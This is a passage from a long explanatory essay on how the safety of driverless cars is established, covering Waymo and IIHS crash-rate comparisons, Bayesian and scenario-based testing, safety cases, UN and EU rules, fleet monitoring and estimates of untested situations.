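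They reduced 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024 to 977 separate incidents, then to 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. For each crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymos with no human driver.

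Waymo's cars drove 50 million miles without a driver in that period, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways, was 4.06, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes.

Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but Teoh and colleagues counted the doubtful cases against Waymo. Counting only the 25 clear cases would raise the reduction to 88%. The pooled figure could also mislead because Waymo divided its miles among the cities differently from human drivers. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there changes the reduction only slightly, to 67%.

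The results for individual cities vary more. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes. Some types of crash were also too rare for a precise estimate. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above the human one, but the interval runs from 62% below to 269% above.

IIHS president David Harkey said the results show that these cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, IIHS, 2026). The results apply only to Waymo. Cruise, a competitor that stopped driverless operation in 2023, had 41 driverless crashes that met the same standard, but IIHS could not calculate a crash rate because Cruise had not published the necessary mileage.

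### Why deaths remain uncertain

The IIHS data also give a human benchmark for deaths. Human-driven vehicles were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is about twice RAND's figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, partly because a two-car crash with one death involves two vehicles.

At that rate, human drivers would average 1.1 fatal crash involvements over Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would also have none one time in three.

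Over 271.3 million miles, the expected number of fatal crashes at the human rate rises to about six, assuming that rate is the same in all of Waymo's current cities. One fatal crash or none would then be good evidence that the fleet is safer than human drivers, but two would fall just short of the usual 95% standard. Even with one, the 95% interval for Waymo's rate would run from almost zero to 93% of the human rate.

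Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes because, it says, it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. It includes them, whoever was at fault, in the category of serious injury or worse. This is sensible, since a fleet could otherwise appear safer if its crashes killed people instead of seriously injuring them. The category contains about three crashes, so at most about three were fatal, excluding any for which Waymo could not obtain the police report.

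In November 2026, a crash involving two Waymos in Phoenix left one person with life-threatening injuries (Wong, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*, 2026). Police were still investigating. Whatever the cause, the comparison depends on so few events that a single death can change its result.

Waymo's count leaves out freeways and crashes in which nothing touched its car, so the pickup that fell from US 101 seems to be excluded on both grounds. Police data also omit vehicles that nothing touched, which makes the comparison fair, but neither count includes crashes that a badly positioned car causes between other road users.

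### Which human drivers to compare with

The two comparisons agree closely on injury crashes overall, with Waymo's rate 82% lower by its own calculation and 81% lower by IIHS's. For San Francisco they differ a great deal:

| Injury crashes per million miles, San Francisco | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, through June 2026 | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% |
| IIHS, 2022–2024 | 1.27 | 0.31 | 76% |

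Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate is more than five times IIHS's, partly because Waymo adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police and IIHS does not. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and crowded areas have more crashes. IIHS used the whole urban area, which includes Oakland. Waymo's comparison is more relevant, but it depends on more assumptions. Without the adjustment for unreported injuries, its overall reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

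Other choices have smaller or less certain effects:

- **Time of day.** Human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m., according to Waymo's *Do time of day and day of week matter*. Waymo's main comparison does not adjust for this, so if its cars do more of their driving at night than people do, the comparison understates their advantage.
- **Empty cars.** Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS sample, 31 had nobody inside who could be hurt. Waymo replies that crashes with an airbag deployment, which do not depend on whether its car is occupied, fell by about as much as injury crashes.
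- **Newer cars.** Part of the advantage might come from modern vehicles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an insurance study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars. Vehicle age therefore explains little of the difference.
- **Impaired drivers.** The human average includes drunk and distracted people. Beating it shows that replacing average driving with Waymos would reduce crashes, but a sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat. Nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate.

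A simpler mistake, comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles with human drivers' crashes, can reverse the result. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A driverless fleet counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate is comparable only with the 3.3. A fleet with 2.5 crashed vehicles per million miles is safer than human drivers, but would look more dangerous if compared with the 1.9.

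### Which software drove the miles

Waymo drove its 271.3 million miles with many versions of its software. The company defends combining the miles by noting that recent ones make up most of the total and that smaller samples would give less certain results. Both points are true, but the combined record doesn't isolate the safety of the version passengers now ride with.

The fleet is now large enough to reduce the problem. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles by the end of March, and it drove about 50 million of those in the last three months. Over 50 million miles, human drivers would have had about 190 injury crashes, including 10 or 11 with a serious injury or death, and one fatal crash. If a single version had driven all those miles, three months would be enough to judge it on injuries, but deaths would have to be inferred from the injuries or from earlier versions.

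A change of ODD raises the same difficulty. The cities in Waymo's comparison, including Phoenix, have no appreciable snow, so miles driven there provide little evidence about braking on ice. Waymo's freeway mileage is still too small for a separate result.

### What prior confidence adds

Few assessors would judge a new car by its mileage alone, because they also know how engineers designed it and how it did in earlier tests. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) combines such knowledge with road evidence. Xingyu Zhao, Lorenzo Strigini and others applied it to road testing in 2019. Zhao and colleagues later listed it among the main statistical methods in a paper on scenario testing.

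Ordinary Bayesian inference requires the assessor to assign a probability to every possible failure rate before seeing the evidence, and those probabilities are hard to justify. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires only a partial statement of belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate." Many distributions fit that statement, and CBI uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

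For a failure-free record, the worst case is easy to find. Let θ be the prior confidence that the rate is at most ε, let p be the human rate, and let n be the miles driven without a death. The least favourable distribution puts all of θ exactly at ε, and the rest just above p. A much more dangerous car would probably have killed someone already, so the most persistent doubt is about a car only slightly worse than human drivers. The confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is then

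confidence = θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

With p at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε at a tenth of that, reaching 95% confidence takes

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most a tenth of the human one | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | none |

Strong prior confidence can therefore replace most of the mileage. A prior of 50% requires more miles than RAND's 275 million because RAND's test limits the chance that a car at the human death rate would pass, while CBI gives the probability that the car being tested is at least as safe as human drivers.

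Stronger claims remain difficult to support. Suppose the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the car is ten times safer than human drivers and wants to reach 95%. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of the probability lies just above the target rate. A car slightly above the target is almost as likely to drive the same miles cleanly as a car at the target, so confidence stays at 90% however far the fleet drives. To raise it, the assessor needs some prior confidence in an even lower rate. With 90% confidence that the car is a hundred times safer, the assessor would need about 760 million clean miles.

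The developer also needs a basis for the prior. According to Zhao and colleagues, finding suitable priors for automated vehicles and translating them into beliefs about failure rates is an open problem. If the developer bases the 90% on a scenario catalogue, the catalogue's gaps carry over into the calculation, and 76 million clean miles would not show whether the 90% was justified.

### Which method removes more risk

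Testing also lets engineers find and repair faults. Zhao and colleagues show that testing in difficult situations chosen for a catalogue is not always a faster way to do this than ordinary driving, though catalogue builders expect it to be.

Their model has one fault, which makes the ADS fail in a share q of real encounters. If a test reveals the fault, engineers repair it completely and introduce no new one, so the failure probability becomes zero. Otherwise it stays at q. After t random encounters, the chance that the fault has stayed hidden is (1 − q)^t, so the expected failure probability is

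q(1 − q)^t

In a scenario test, engineers divide the ODD into categories and run t_i tests in category i, each with a chance d_i of revealing the fault. The expected failure probability is

q × (1 − d₁)^t₁ × (1 − d₂)^t₂ × … × (1 − dₙ)^tₙ

For two illustrative faults, the table compares 10,000 random encounters with 100 tests in each of 100 categories. Each fault occurs in only one category, and tests within a category follow the natural frequencies.

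| | Fault in a rare situation | Fault in a common situation |
|---|---|---|
| How common the category is | 1 encounter in 10,000 | 1 encounter in 2 |
| How often the ADS fails in it | 10% | 0.1% |
| Failures per million encounters before testing | 10 | 500 |
| Expected after random driving | 9.0 | 3.4 |
| Expected after scenario tests | 0.0003 | 452 |

The first fault might occur when a motorcycle cuts in during heavy rain. Random driving would probably include one such encounter, with a 10% chance of failure, while the catalogue includes 100. The second might be an occasional misjudgement when following another car. Random driving would include about 5,000 such encounters, but the catalogue includes only 100, and the other 99% of its tests cover different situations.

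Now suppose an ADS has 20 faults of the first kind, each in its own category, and one of the second. Together they cause 700 failures per million encounters. If the results for the separate faults are added up, the catalogue should find about 20 faults, and repairing them would leave 452 failures per million. Random driving should find only about three, but repairing those would leave 184. The catalogue finds nearly seven times as many faults, yet the repaired ADS fails more than twice as often as it would after random driving. A count of repaired faults is therefore a poor measure of progress unless each fault is weighted by how often it causes a failure.

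A good test engineer would do better than this by concentrating on difficult values within each category. If that made the common fault ten times easier to find, the fault would still cause 183 failures per million after catalogue testing, down from 452 but far more than the 3.4 after random driving.

Some faults spread across many categories. For these, a scenario test is better than random driving in the model only if its average chance of revealing the fault is higher than q. If an ADS brakes for shadows and no test includes a shadow, every d_i is zero, and running more of these tests will not reveal the fault. Random driving will eventually find it, and sooner if the fault matters more often.

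### The public bears the risk

The model includes the number of tests but leaves out the injuries they may cause. A failure in simulation gives engineers a report, but a failure on a public road may kill someone. Over the 275 million miles of RAND's test, a fleet with the same death rate as human drivers should cause about three deaths, and a fleet twice as dangerous should cause six. Pedestrians, unlike passengers, have not chosen to take this risk.

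Waymo responds by citing a RAND study that modelled early and late deployment. The study found that launching cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones. That argument assumes the cars are already safer than human drivers at launch, which road mileage was supposed to establish.

Gradual expansion is a better answer. Waymo drove less than a million driverless miles before 2023 and had reached about 10 million by the end of that year. By IIHS's count, human drivers would have had about 40 police-reported crashes over that distance, and Waymo had 17. The expected number of involvements in fatal crashes was only 0.2. Minor crashes could therefore have shown that the software was a generally bad driver before the fleet had driven far enough for a death to be likely.

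This protection works only if minor crashes predict fatal ones. Suppose an ADS almost never scrapes another car, but once every 20 million miles it fails to detect a pedestrian and kills them. It would be more than twice as deadly as human drivers, yet it would have about a 60% chance of driving 10 million miles without killing anyone. The company would then expand the fleet because the record on minor crashes was also excellent.

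Gradual expansion also cannot justify the first driverless mile, or the first in snow. Waymo uses a safety case to decide beforehand when a new version is ready, and uses its crash record afterwards to check whether that method of deciding was sound.

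## The case for combining partial evidence and monitoring the fleet

A company starting driverless operation in a new city, or in snow, has no crash record for those conditions. It has to rely on simulation, track tests, supervised driving and an account of how its engineers work, all of which are incomplete. Supporters of combining evidence argue that each kind has different gaps, so one can check what another assumes, and that the company can monitor the fleet after launch for problems they all missed.

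Simon Burton, then a director of vehicle safety at Bosch, describes how simulation and road tests complement each other in the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020). Engineers can control and repeat a simulation, so it suits rare events and those too dangerous to stage. But simulation mainly shows that a car can cope with known causes of failure, so Burton expects that some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary. Road tests tend to reveal common problems and those that appear only when all the parts work together. When something unexpected happens in a road test, engineers can recreate it in simulation and vary it to find where the car begins to fail.

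Supporters of the other methods concede much of this. PEGASUS used road driving to find surprises, and Waymo relies on replays to catch faults, such as braking for shadows, that its collision tests could miss.

No test before launch can rule out every surprise, so the combined approach also needs a plan for detecting and correcting problems that appear later. Driverless cars have an advantage over human drivers here, because a company can use one car's near miss to change the software in all of its cars, while a person's near miss may make that person more careful but doesn't teach other drivers anything.

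### One claim in a safety case

A complete safety case contains many claims, each backed by evidence. The fragment below, with illustrative numbers, supports the claim that, on the motorways in its ODD, an ADS will have at most one collision with a cutting-in vehicle per 10 million miles.

| Part of the argument | Content |
|---|---|
| Simulation evidence | Weighted by frequency, the ADS collides in one of every 2,000 hard cut-ins (time to collision under 2 seconds) and in no milder ones |
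| Track evidence | In 60 staged cut-ins with a soft dummy car, the ADS never collides, and its closest distance to the dummy is within half a metre of the simulator's prediction |
| Assumption about exposure | The ADS meets a hard cut-in at most once every 10,000 miles |
| Road indicator | The number of hard cut-ins per million miles, measured by the fleet's own sensors |

Over 10 million miles, the ADS would meet 1,000 hard cut-ins and collide in an average of 0.5 of them. That is one collision every 20 million miles, half the rate the claim allows.

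The track tests alone could not support this rate, since 60 runs without a collision only show that the ADS collides in fewer than about 5% of such cases. The tests are used to check the simulator, which then provides the rate.

The exposure assumption is the weak point if it comes from recordings of human drivers. If the ADS kept longer gaps and so attracted three times as many hard cut-ins, it would have a collision every 6.7 million miles, and the claim would be false even though every test result was correct.

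The road indicator can reveal this quickly. The assumption allows 100 hard cut-ins per million miles, and the claim fails above 200. An alarm set at 150 would almost never go off by chance if the true rate were 100, and would almost always go off if it were 200. A fleet driving as much as Waymo's did in early 2026 would cover a million miles in about two days. Checking the claim by counting collisions would take the same fleet nearly two months, because it would have to drive 30 million miles without one.

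The indicator would not help with the transporter whose backward-facing load confuses the software, because the transporter may cut in gently. Engineers would need another indicator, such as how often the cameras and lidar disagree about what an object is. That indicator could reveal the problem even if nobody had anticipated transporters, but engineers would first have to think of tracking sensor disagreements.

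### UL 4600 and its safety performance indicators

Underwriters Laboratories developed UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous vehicles, with the safety researcher Philip Koopman. It explains that UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the standard gives criteria for assessing a safety case but does not prescribe what the case should look like.

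An assessor could therefore use UL 4600 to object that the cut-in argument lacks evidence about exposure, but not to decide whether one collision every 10 million miles is safe enough. This flexibility suits a technology that changes quickly, but it also lets a company write a well-organised safety case around a weak target.

The standard calls its road indicators safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) explains that they include leading and lagging measures. A lagging indicator counts harm that has already happened, such as collisions. A leading indicator gives earlier warning, for example by counting the pedestrians that one sensor fails to detect. The article also warns against applying the term to measures of ordinary performance unrelated to safety.

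Koopman (2021) lists further examples, including how often a car enters the buffer zone around a pedestrian, how long it follows another vehicle too closely and how often several sensors fail together. He also includes defects found in maintenance and inspections, which no driving test would measure.

Koopman derives the indicators from the safety case, so a bad reading points to a particular part of the argument. Too many hard cut-ins would disprove the assumption about exposure even if the fleet had never had a crash. Engineers have to set the limit before they see the data, because otherwise they could easily explain away an awkward result.

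### The United Nations method

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the main international forum for vehicle rules, presented a method in February 2021 that combines several "pillars" of evidence. A scenario catalogue supplies cases for simulation, track tests and road tests. An authority also audits the manufacturer's safety management, and the manufacturer monitors its cars after launch.

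For cut-ins, simulation would cover thousands of combinations of speed and gap, and track tests would repeat a few of them with a real car. Road tests would show how the car behaves among drivers whose actions aren't scripted. Auditors would ask how the company chose its range of gaps and who has the authority to stop a release. Monitoring the fleet would then check the result in traffic.

Combining methods helps most when their weaknesses are unrelated. Suppose simulation, track tests and road tests each have a one in ten chance of missing a serious fault. If the misses are independent, only one fault in 1,000 will escape all three. But if the tests take their scenarios from the same catalogue, all three may miss a fault that depends on an unlisted situation, and the chance of a fault escaping them all stays much closer to one in ten. Monitoring the fleet adds more protection than another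 test from the catalogue would, because cars in traffic also meet situations the catalogue omits.

The Turing Award winner Joseph Sifakis raises a more fundamental objection in the interview *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* (Xiao 肖, 2026). He argues that engineers need a coverage criterion, a way to show that their tests include all possible dangerous situations, and that nobody has one for driverless cars. Without it, he sees no scientific basis for declaring a robotaxi safe. He dismisses claims of 10 to 11 billion accident-free simulated miles unless the company relates those miles to real driving and states the test conditions.

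Supporters of combined evidence can agree with Sifakis about coverage and still want to launch. They argue in their safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable, which is a weaker claim than saying they have tested every danger. But they need to explain how they know the remaining risk is small.

### When a simulator is credible

Under the new UN rules, virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out such a check in detail. In simplified form, the manufacturer has to:

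1. state what the simulator is for, which parts of the ODD it covers and what it leaves out;
2. check the code for errors and search for combinations of inputs that produce unrealistic behaviour;
3. vary the inputs to find out which ones affect the results most;
4. compare simulated and physical results, such as positions, detection rates and the moment when braking begins;
5. estimate the remaining uncertainty and add a safety margin where necessary.

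In the track tests for the cut-in claim, the simulator's predicted distances were wrong by up to half a metre. If a simulated cut-in ends with 30 centimetres to spare, the real car might have collided, so the manufacturer should not count it as a pass.

The manufacturer also has to keep every version of the simulator that produced evidence for approval, and be able to exactly repeat runs that contain random elements. Without such records, an authority could not tell whether a better result came from a safer car or a changed simulator.

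Under the European regulation, the manufacturer proposes and justifies a tolerance for the difference between simulation and reality, as there is no general numerical limit. The authority reviews the documents and may carry out physical tests, but it cannot substitute its own judgement of the simulation team's expertise for the manufacturer's. The regulation also requires enough validation scenarios to ensure that the simulator works equally well outside them, which is hard to demonstrate.

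Regulators are still discussing some of the same questions for vehicle rules in general. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) summarises a May 2026 workshop after which participants still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility, among other points.

### The rules in late 2026

In June 2026 the UN forum approved a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation (GTR). According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN Regulation will bind the countries that apply it, and they will recognise one another's approvals. The EU, Japan and South Korea belong to this system. The GTR is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to turn it into national law.

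A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object to the UN Regulation, draft Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will become binding around the end of January 2027. UN News expected the new rules to enter into force sooner, in roughly a month.

Both texts cover Level 3 and above and require the ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, a benchmark also found in ISO 34502. They require simulation, track and road evidence but leave much of the choice of tests to the manufacturer and assessor. According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative said the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

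Assessors can use virtual tests even to confirm the safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an explanation, proposed by the European Commission in April 2026, that such tests should stay within what the simulator can handle. A June proposal would also require manufacturers to document each simulator's scope and limitations, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 is stricter about physical tests. Manufacturers can use simulation, particularly for situations that are hard to stage, but approval cannot be based on simulation alone. The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, chosen to suit the ODD. These include cut-ins by cars, motorcycles and bicycles at different speeds and distances, some so sudden that the car cannot avoid a collision.

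The European list also contains a test for unnecessary braking. The car must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. This is close to the case of the car that brakes for shadows, but none of the listed braking tests includes a shadow, although the regulation mentions shadows when it defines operational safety. An authority can ask for additional scenarios, so shadows would be tested only if somebody thought of them.

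The EU regulation covers vehicles on predefined routes or in predefined areas, as well as automated valet parking. The EU has allowed fully automated vehicles only in small series, with at most 1,500 registrations of each type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* began to lift that limit in March 2026, starting with valet parking, where the car may not exceed 30 km/h.

Xiao reports that China published its mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, in August 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told the UN working party in January that the corresponding national rule built on the draft GTR and added more detailed provisions.

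The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in May 2026. Streetsblog reports that in July the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards. A separate bill on automated trucks would require manufacturers to produce a safety case, according to ULSE, the organisation that now promotes UL 4600.

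| Rules | Status | Role of simulation |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Draft, open to objections until the end of January 2027 | Part of the safety case, alongside track and road tests; some confirmatory tests may be virtual |
| UN GTR | Approved in June 2026; countries choose whether to adopt it | The same combination of evidence |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | Supports the safety argument but cannot replace the required physical tests |
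| China's GB 44721-2026 | Takes effect on 1 July 2027 | Probably similar to the GTR, since China built on its draft |
| US federal performance standards | In development | No federal requirement yet |

The European approach protects better against a faulty simulator, because a real car has to perform in front of an official. But a few dozen physical tests reveal almost nothing about rare failures. The UN approach allows much more evidence, but it depends more on assessors who can recognise a weak argument.

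### How developers decide to launch

Waymo's 2020 paper on readiness divides the company's safety work into three layers: the hardware, the behaviour of the driving software, and operations such as fleet management and incident response. Before launching in a particular ODD, the company reviews the results from all three layers, including the collision tests against a model driver. It makes the final decision using engineering judgement and has no formula for adding the results together.

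Zoox, which runs robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals, published a safety framework in August 2026. InsideEVs' *Here's How Zoox's Robotaxi Safety Testing Will Work* lists the framework's three parts as hardware, software and operations. The framework emphasises finding the root cause of each failure. For example, a robotaxi may keep stopping in a bicycle lane because of a planning fault, an out-of-date map or a badly chosen pick-up point. Repairing the planning software would fix only the first of these.

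Both companies are right to include operations, because a car can drive well and still cause danger if nobody responds when it gets stuck. Outsiders cannot easily see how bad a result would have to be to stop a launch. InsideEVs points out that it is also unclear whether Zoox will publish its test results. Without them, readers of a public framework can judge what the company tests but not how well it performs.

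### What monitoring can catch

Under the EU regulation, a manufacturer must report a crash without delay if someone needs medical help, an airbag deploys or the damage exceeds a set threshold. It has a month to report certain other problems that it must fix, such as a car driving outside its ODD. Each year it must also show that the fleet's record is consistent with the safety assessment made before launch. If it changes the car to deal with a serious new problem, it must describe any scenarios that nobody had anticipated. The regulation therefore allows for gaps in the original scenario catalogue.

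Crashes are too rare to give early warning, so Burton suggests using near misses and extreme value theory, which estimates rare events from the most extreme observations. Suppose a fleet comes within 2 metres of another road user once every 1,000 miles, and within 1 metre once every 10,000. Extending the trend suggests contact about once every 100,000 miles. This works only if crashes are more extreme versions of the recorded near misses. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian may hit them without a series of increasingly close near misses beforehand.

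How much protection monitoring gives depends on whether warning signs are visible, how many the company records and how quickly it acts. Suppose a fault kills one person every 20 million miles and causes 100 near misses for each death, in a fleet that drives 500,000 miles a day. Engineers start repairing the fault after ten recorded near misses or the first death, whichever comes first, and the fleet keeps driving while they work.

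| Near misses recorded | Time to repair | Expected deaths before the repair |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10 days | 0.34 |
| One in ten | 10 days | 0.86 |
| None | 10 days | 1.25 |
| All | 90 days | 2.34 |

In this example, slow repair leads to more deaths than recording no near misses, so good data are of little use to a company that takes three months to respond. An operator can avoid most of the later deaths by suspending the fleet or restricting its ODD as soon as the pattern appears, but that costs money and disappoints customers. Managers therefore need to decide in advance what evidence will lead them to suspend or restrict the fleet.

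Recording every near miss is difficult too. If the software fails to detect a pedestrian, it will not record a near miss with that person. Another sensor may reveal the mistake, but only if it detected the pedestrian and somebody compares its data with the software's record. Companies also have an interest in classifying doubtful events as harmless, so an authority needs access to enough data to check their classifications.

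Some harms do not appear in crash records, so an operator could have an excellent crash record while its cars delayed ambulances. In July 2026 NHTSA warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Streetsblog cites this warning to argue that safety standards should also test how cars behave when normal traffic rules no longer apply, such as when a police officer directs traffic against the signals.

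### The comparison with aviation and medicines

Supporters of monitoring reply that society already accepts this approach in medicine and aviation. If 3,000 people take a new medicine in trials and none has a particular side effect, the trials show with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about one in 1,000. Regulators approve medicines on such evidence and then collect reports of rarer effects from doctors and patients. Aviation authorities certify new aircraft before airlines have flown them for millions of hours, then use incident reports to find problems the tests missed.

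This is a good answer to anyone who would wait for complete proof before allowing driverless cars. But patients usually choose to take the risk, unlike pedestrians near a driverless car. Pilots can also report near misses, whereas an empty robotaxi has nobody on board to notice one. Its detailed recordings only partly make up for this, because someone has to know what to look for.

Fleet monitoring can fail even in aviation if the response to a known danger is too weak. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, investigators soon suspected a flight-control system that relied on a single sensor. Regulators issued instructions to pilots but let the model keep flying, and a second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

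## Can the risk from situations missing from the library be estimated?

Fleet monitoring reveals an unlisted danger only after cars have met it on the road. Before launch, a developer would like to know how much danger the scenario library leaves out. That depends on two quantities:

deaths per mile from unlisted situations = unlisted encounters per mile × chance that such an encounter is fatal

The risk from situations missing from the library depends partly on the unseen probability, which is the share of future encounters that belong to categories absent from the library. Engineers can estimate this share without knowing what the missing categories are. The risk also depends on how the ADS behaves in situations that nobody has described, which is much harder to estimate.

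### How long a rare category takes to appear

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, wanted a rule for when a developer can stop collecting recordings. They used the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many football stickers a child must buy at random to complete the set. The number depends mostly on the rarest sticker, so they added one hypothetical, undiscovered scenario category to the known ones and simulated how many encounters it would take to see every category at least once.

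When the imaginary category is much rarer than the others, the failure-free formula for road miles gives nearly the same result. If the category makes up a share p of all encounters, then at 95% confidence

encounters needed = 3 / p

If a category of situation occurs once in 10,000 encounters, testers need about 30,000 encounters to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and about 3 million if it occurs once in a million.

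One of the examples, which is invented, has 50,000 recorded motorway encounters in 45 categories. To be 99% confident of seeing a category that occurs once in 10,000 encounters, the developer would need 46,561 encounters, so the recordings are sufficient. For a category that occurs once in 100,000, the developer would need 512,982 and would have to keep recording. Two of the other three data sets are also invented.

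The 99% in the first result is the chance that the recordings would have included a category that common if it existed. Hauer and colleagues instead read it as the probability that no such category is missing. They warn that the calculation treats encounters as independent, and that more recordings from flat country are unlikely to show what happens in the mountains.

The formula covers one missing category at a time, but a developer needs to know how common all the missing categories are together. A thousand missing categories that each occur once in a million encounters would together account for one encounter in 1,000. About 50 of these categories would appear in 50,000 recorded encounters, nearly all of them only once. Categories seen only once are a sign that many more are still missing.

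### Estimating the unseen from single sightings

The Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses that sign. Biologists use the method to estimate how many animals belong to species they have not yet recorded.

Suppose an engineer has n recorded encounters and removes one at random. Its category is absent from the rest only if it appeared exactly once. If N₁ categories appeared exactly once, the chance of this is N₁/n. The next encounter on the road is in almost the same position as the removed one, so

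unseen probability ≈ N₁ / n

The algebra gives the same answer. If category j makes up a share pⱼ of encounters, the chance that the recordings miss it is (1 − pⱼ)^n, and the expected unseen probability is

sum over all categories of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)^n

The expected number of categories seen exactly once is

sum over all categories of n × pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)^(n−1)

Dividing the second sum by n gives the first, apart from one factor of (1 − pⱼ) in each term, which is very close to 1 for a rare category. The engineer does not need to know the frequencies or the number of categories.

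Suppose human drivers record a million encounters, one per mile, and 40 categories appear exactly once. The probability that the next encounter belongs to an unrecorded category is then about 40 in a million. Over 100 million miles, an ADS would have about 4,000 such encounters. If one in 1,000 of them were fatal, they would cause four deaths, compared with the human rate of 1.09 from all causes. Adding the 40 rare categories to the library does not reduce this figure, because the estimate covers only categories that were never recorded.

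If another 15 categories appeared exactly twice, the estimate's 95% interval would run from about 2,400 to 5,600 unlisted encounters. The share of those encounters that would be fatal is much more uncertain. If one in 10,000 were fatal, the expected number of deaths would fall from 4 to 0.4.

### What a stretch without new categories proves

A developer can also put an upper bound on the unseen probability by fixing the library and then recording more traffic. If n further encounters include no new category, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n. This is the same formula as for failure-free driving, with an encounter in a new category counted in place of a death. One such encounter would raise the bound to about 4.7/n.

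The mileage needed then depends on how dangerous unlisted encounters are. Assuming one encounter per mile, the table gives the number of miles without a new category needed to put the estimated rate of deaths from unlisted situations below the human rate.

| Share of unlisted encounters that are fatal | Miles without a new category |
|---|---|
| All | 275 million |
| One in 10 | 27.5 million |
| One in 1,000 | 275,000 |
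| One in 10,000 | 27,500 |

If every unlisted encounter were fatal, the developer would again need the 275 million miles that RAND calculated. The lower figures come entirely from assuming that most unlisted encounters would not be fatal for the ADS, and counting categories cannot show that this is true.

The method's main advantage is that human drivers can supply these miles before launch. If 10,000 ordinary cars with cameras each drive 10,000 miles a year, they record 100 million miles a year without exposing anyone to an untested ADS. The recordings also remain useful after software updates, because the frequency of unusual events in traffic does not depend on the software version, except where the car's own driving changes how others behave.

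A clean stretch, meaning one with no new categories, may be hard to obtain. With 40 unlisted encounters per million miles, the developer should expect 11 new categories in 275,000 miles, and the chance of seeing none is about one in 60,000. The developer must also choose the starting point in advance, because anyone who keeps recording until a clean stretch turns up will eventually get one by luck.

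### The categories depend on who sorts the traffic

All these calculations require someone to decide when two encounters belong to the same category. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025), Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues tested how much the number of categories matters. They took three-second scenes from highD, a public collection of drone recordings of German motorways. A neural network compressed the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles in each scene and assigned the scene to the most similar of a fixed set of typical scenes, which served as the categories.

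They trained the network on 9,841 scenes and then applied the coupon-collector method. The table gives the number of scenes needed at 95% confidence.

| Categories in use | Imaginary category occurs once in 1,000 scenes | Once in 10,000 | Once in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

In the first column, doubling the number of categories from 64 to 128 makes the task almost eight times longer, because a finer division produces rarer categories and the rarest one determines the total. The figure of 29,986 is about three times the number of training scenes, which is what the formula would give if one of the 128 categories contained a single scene.

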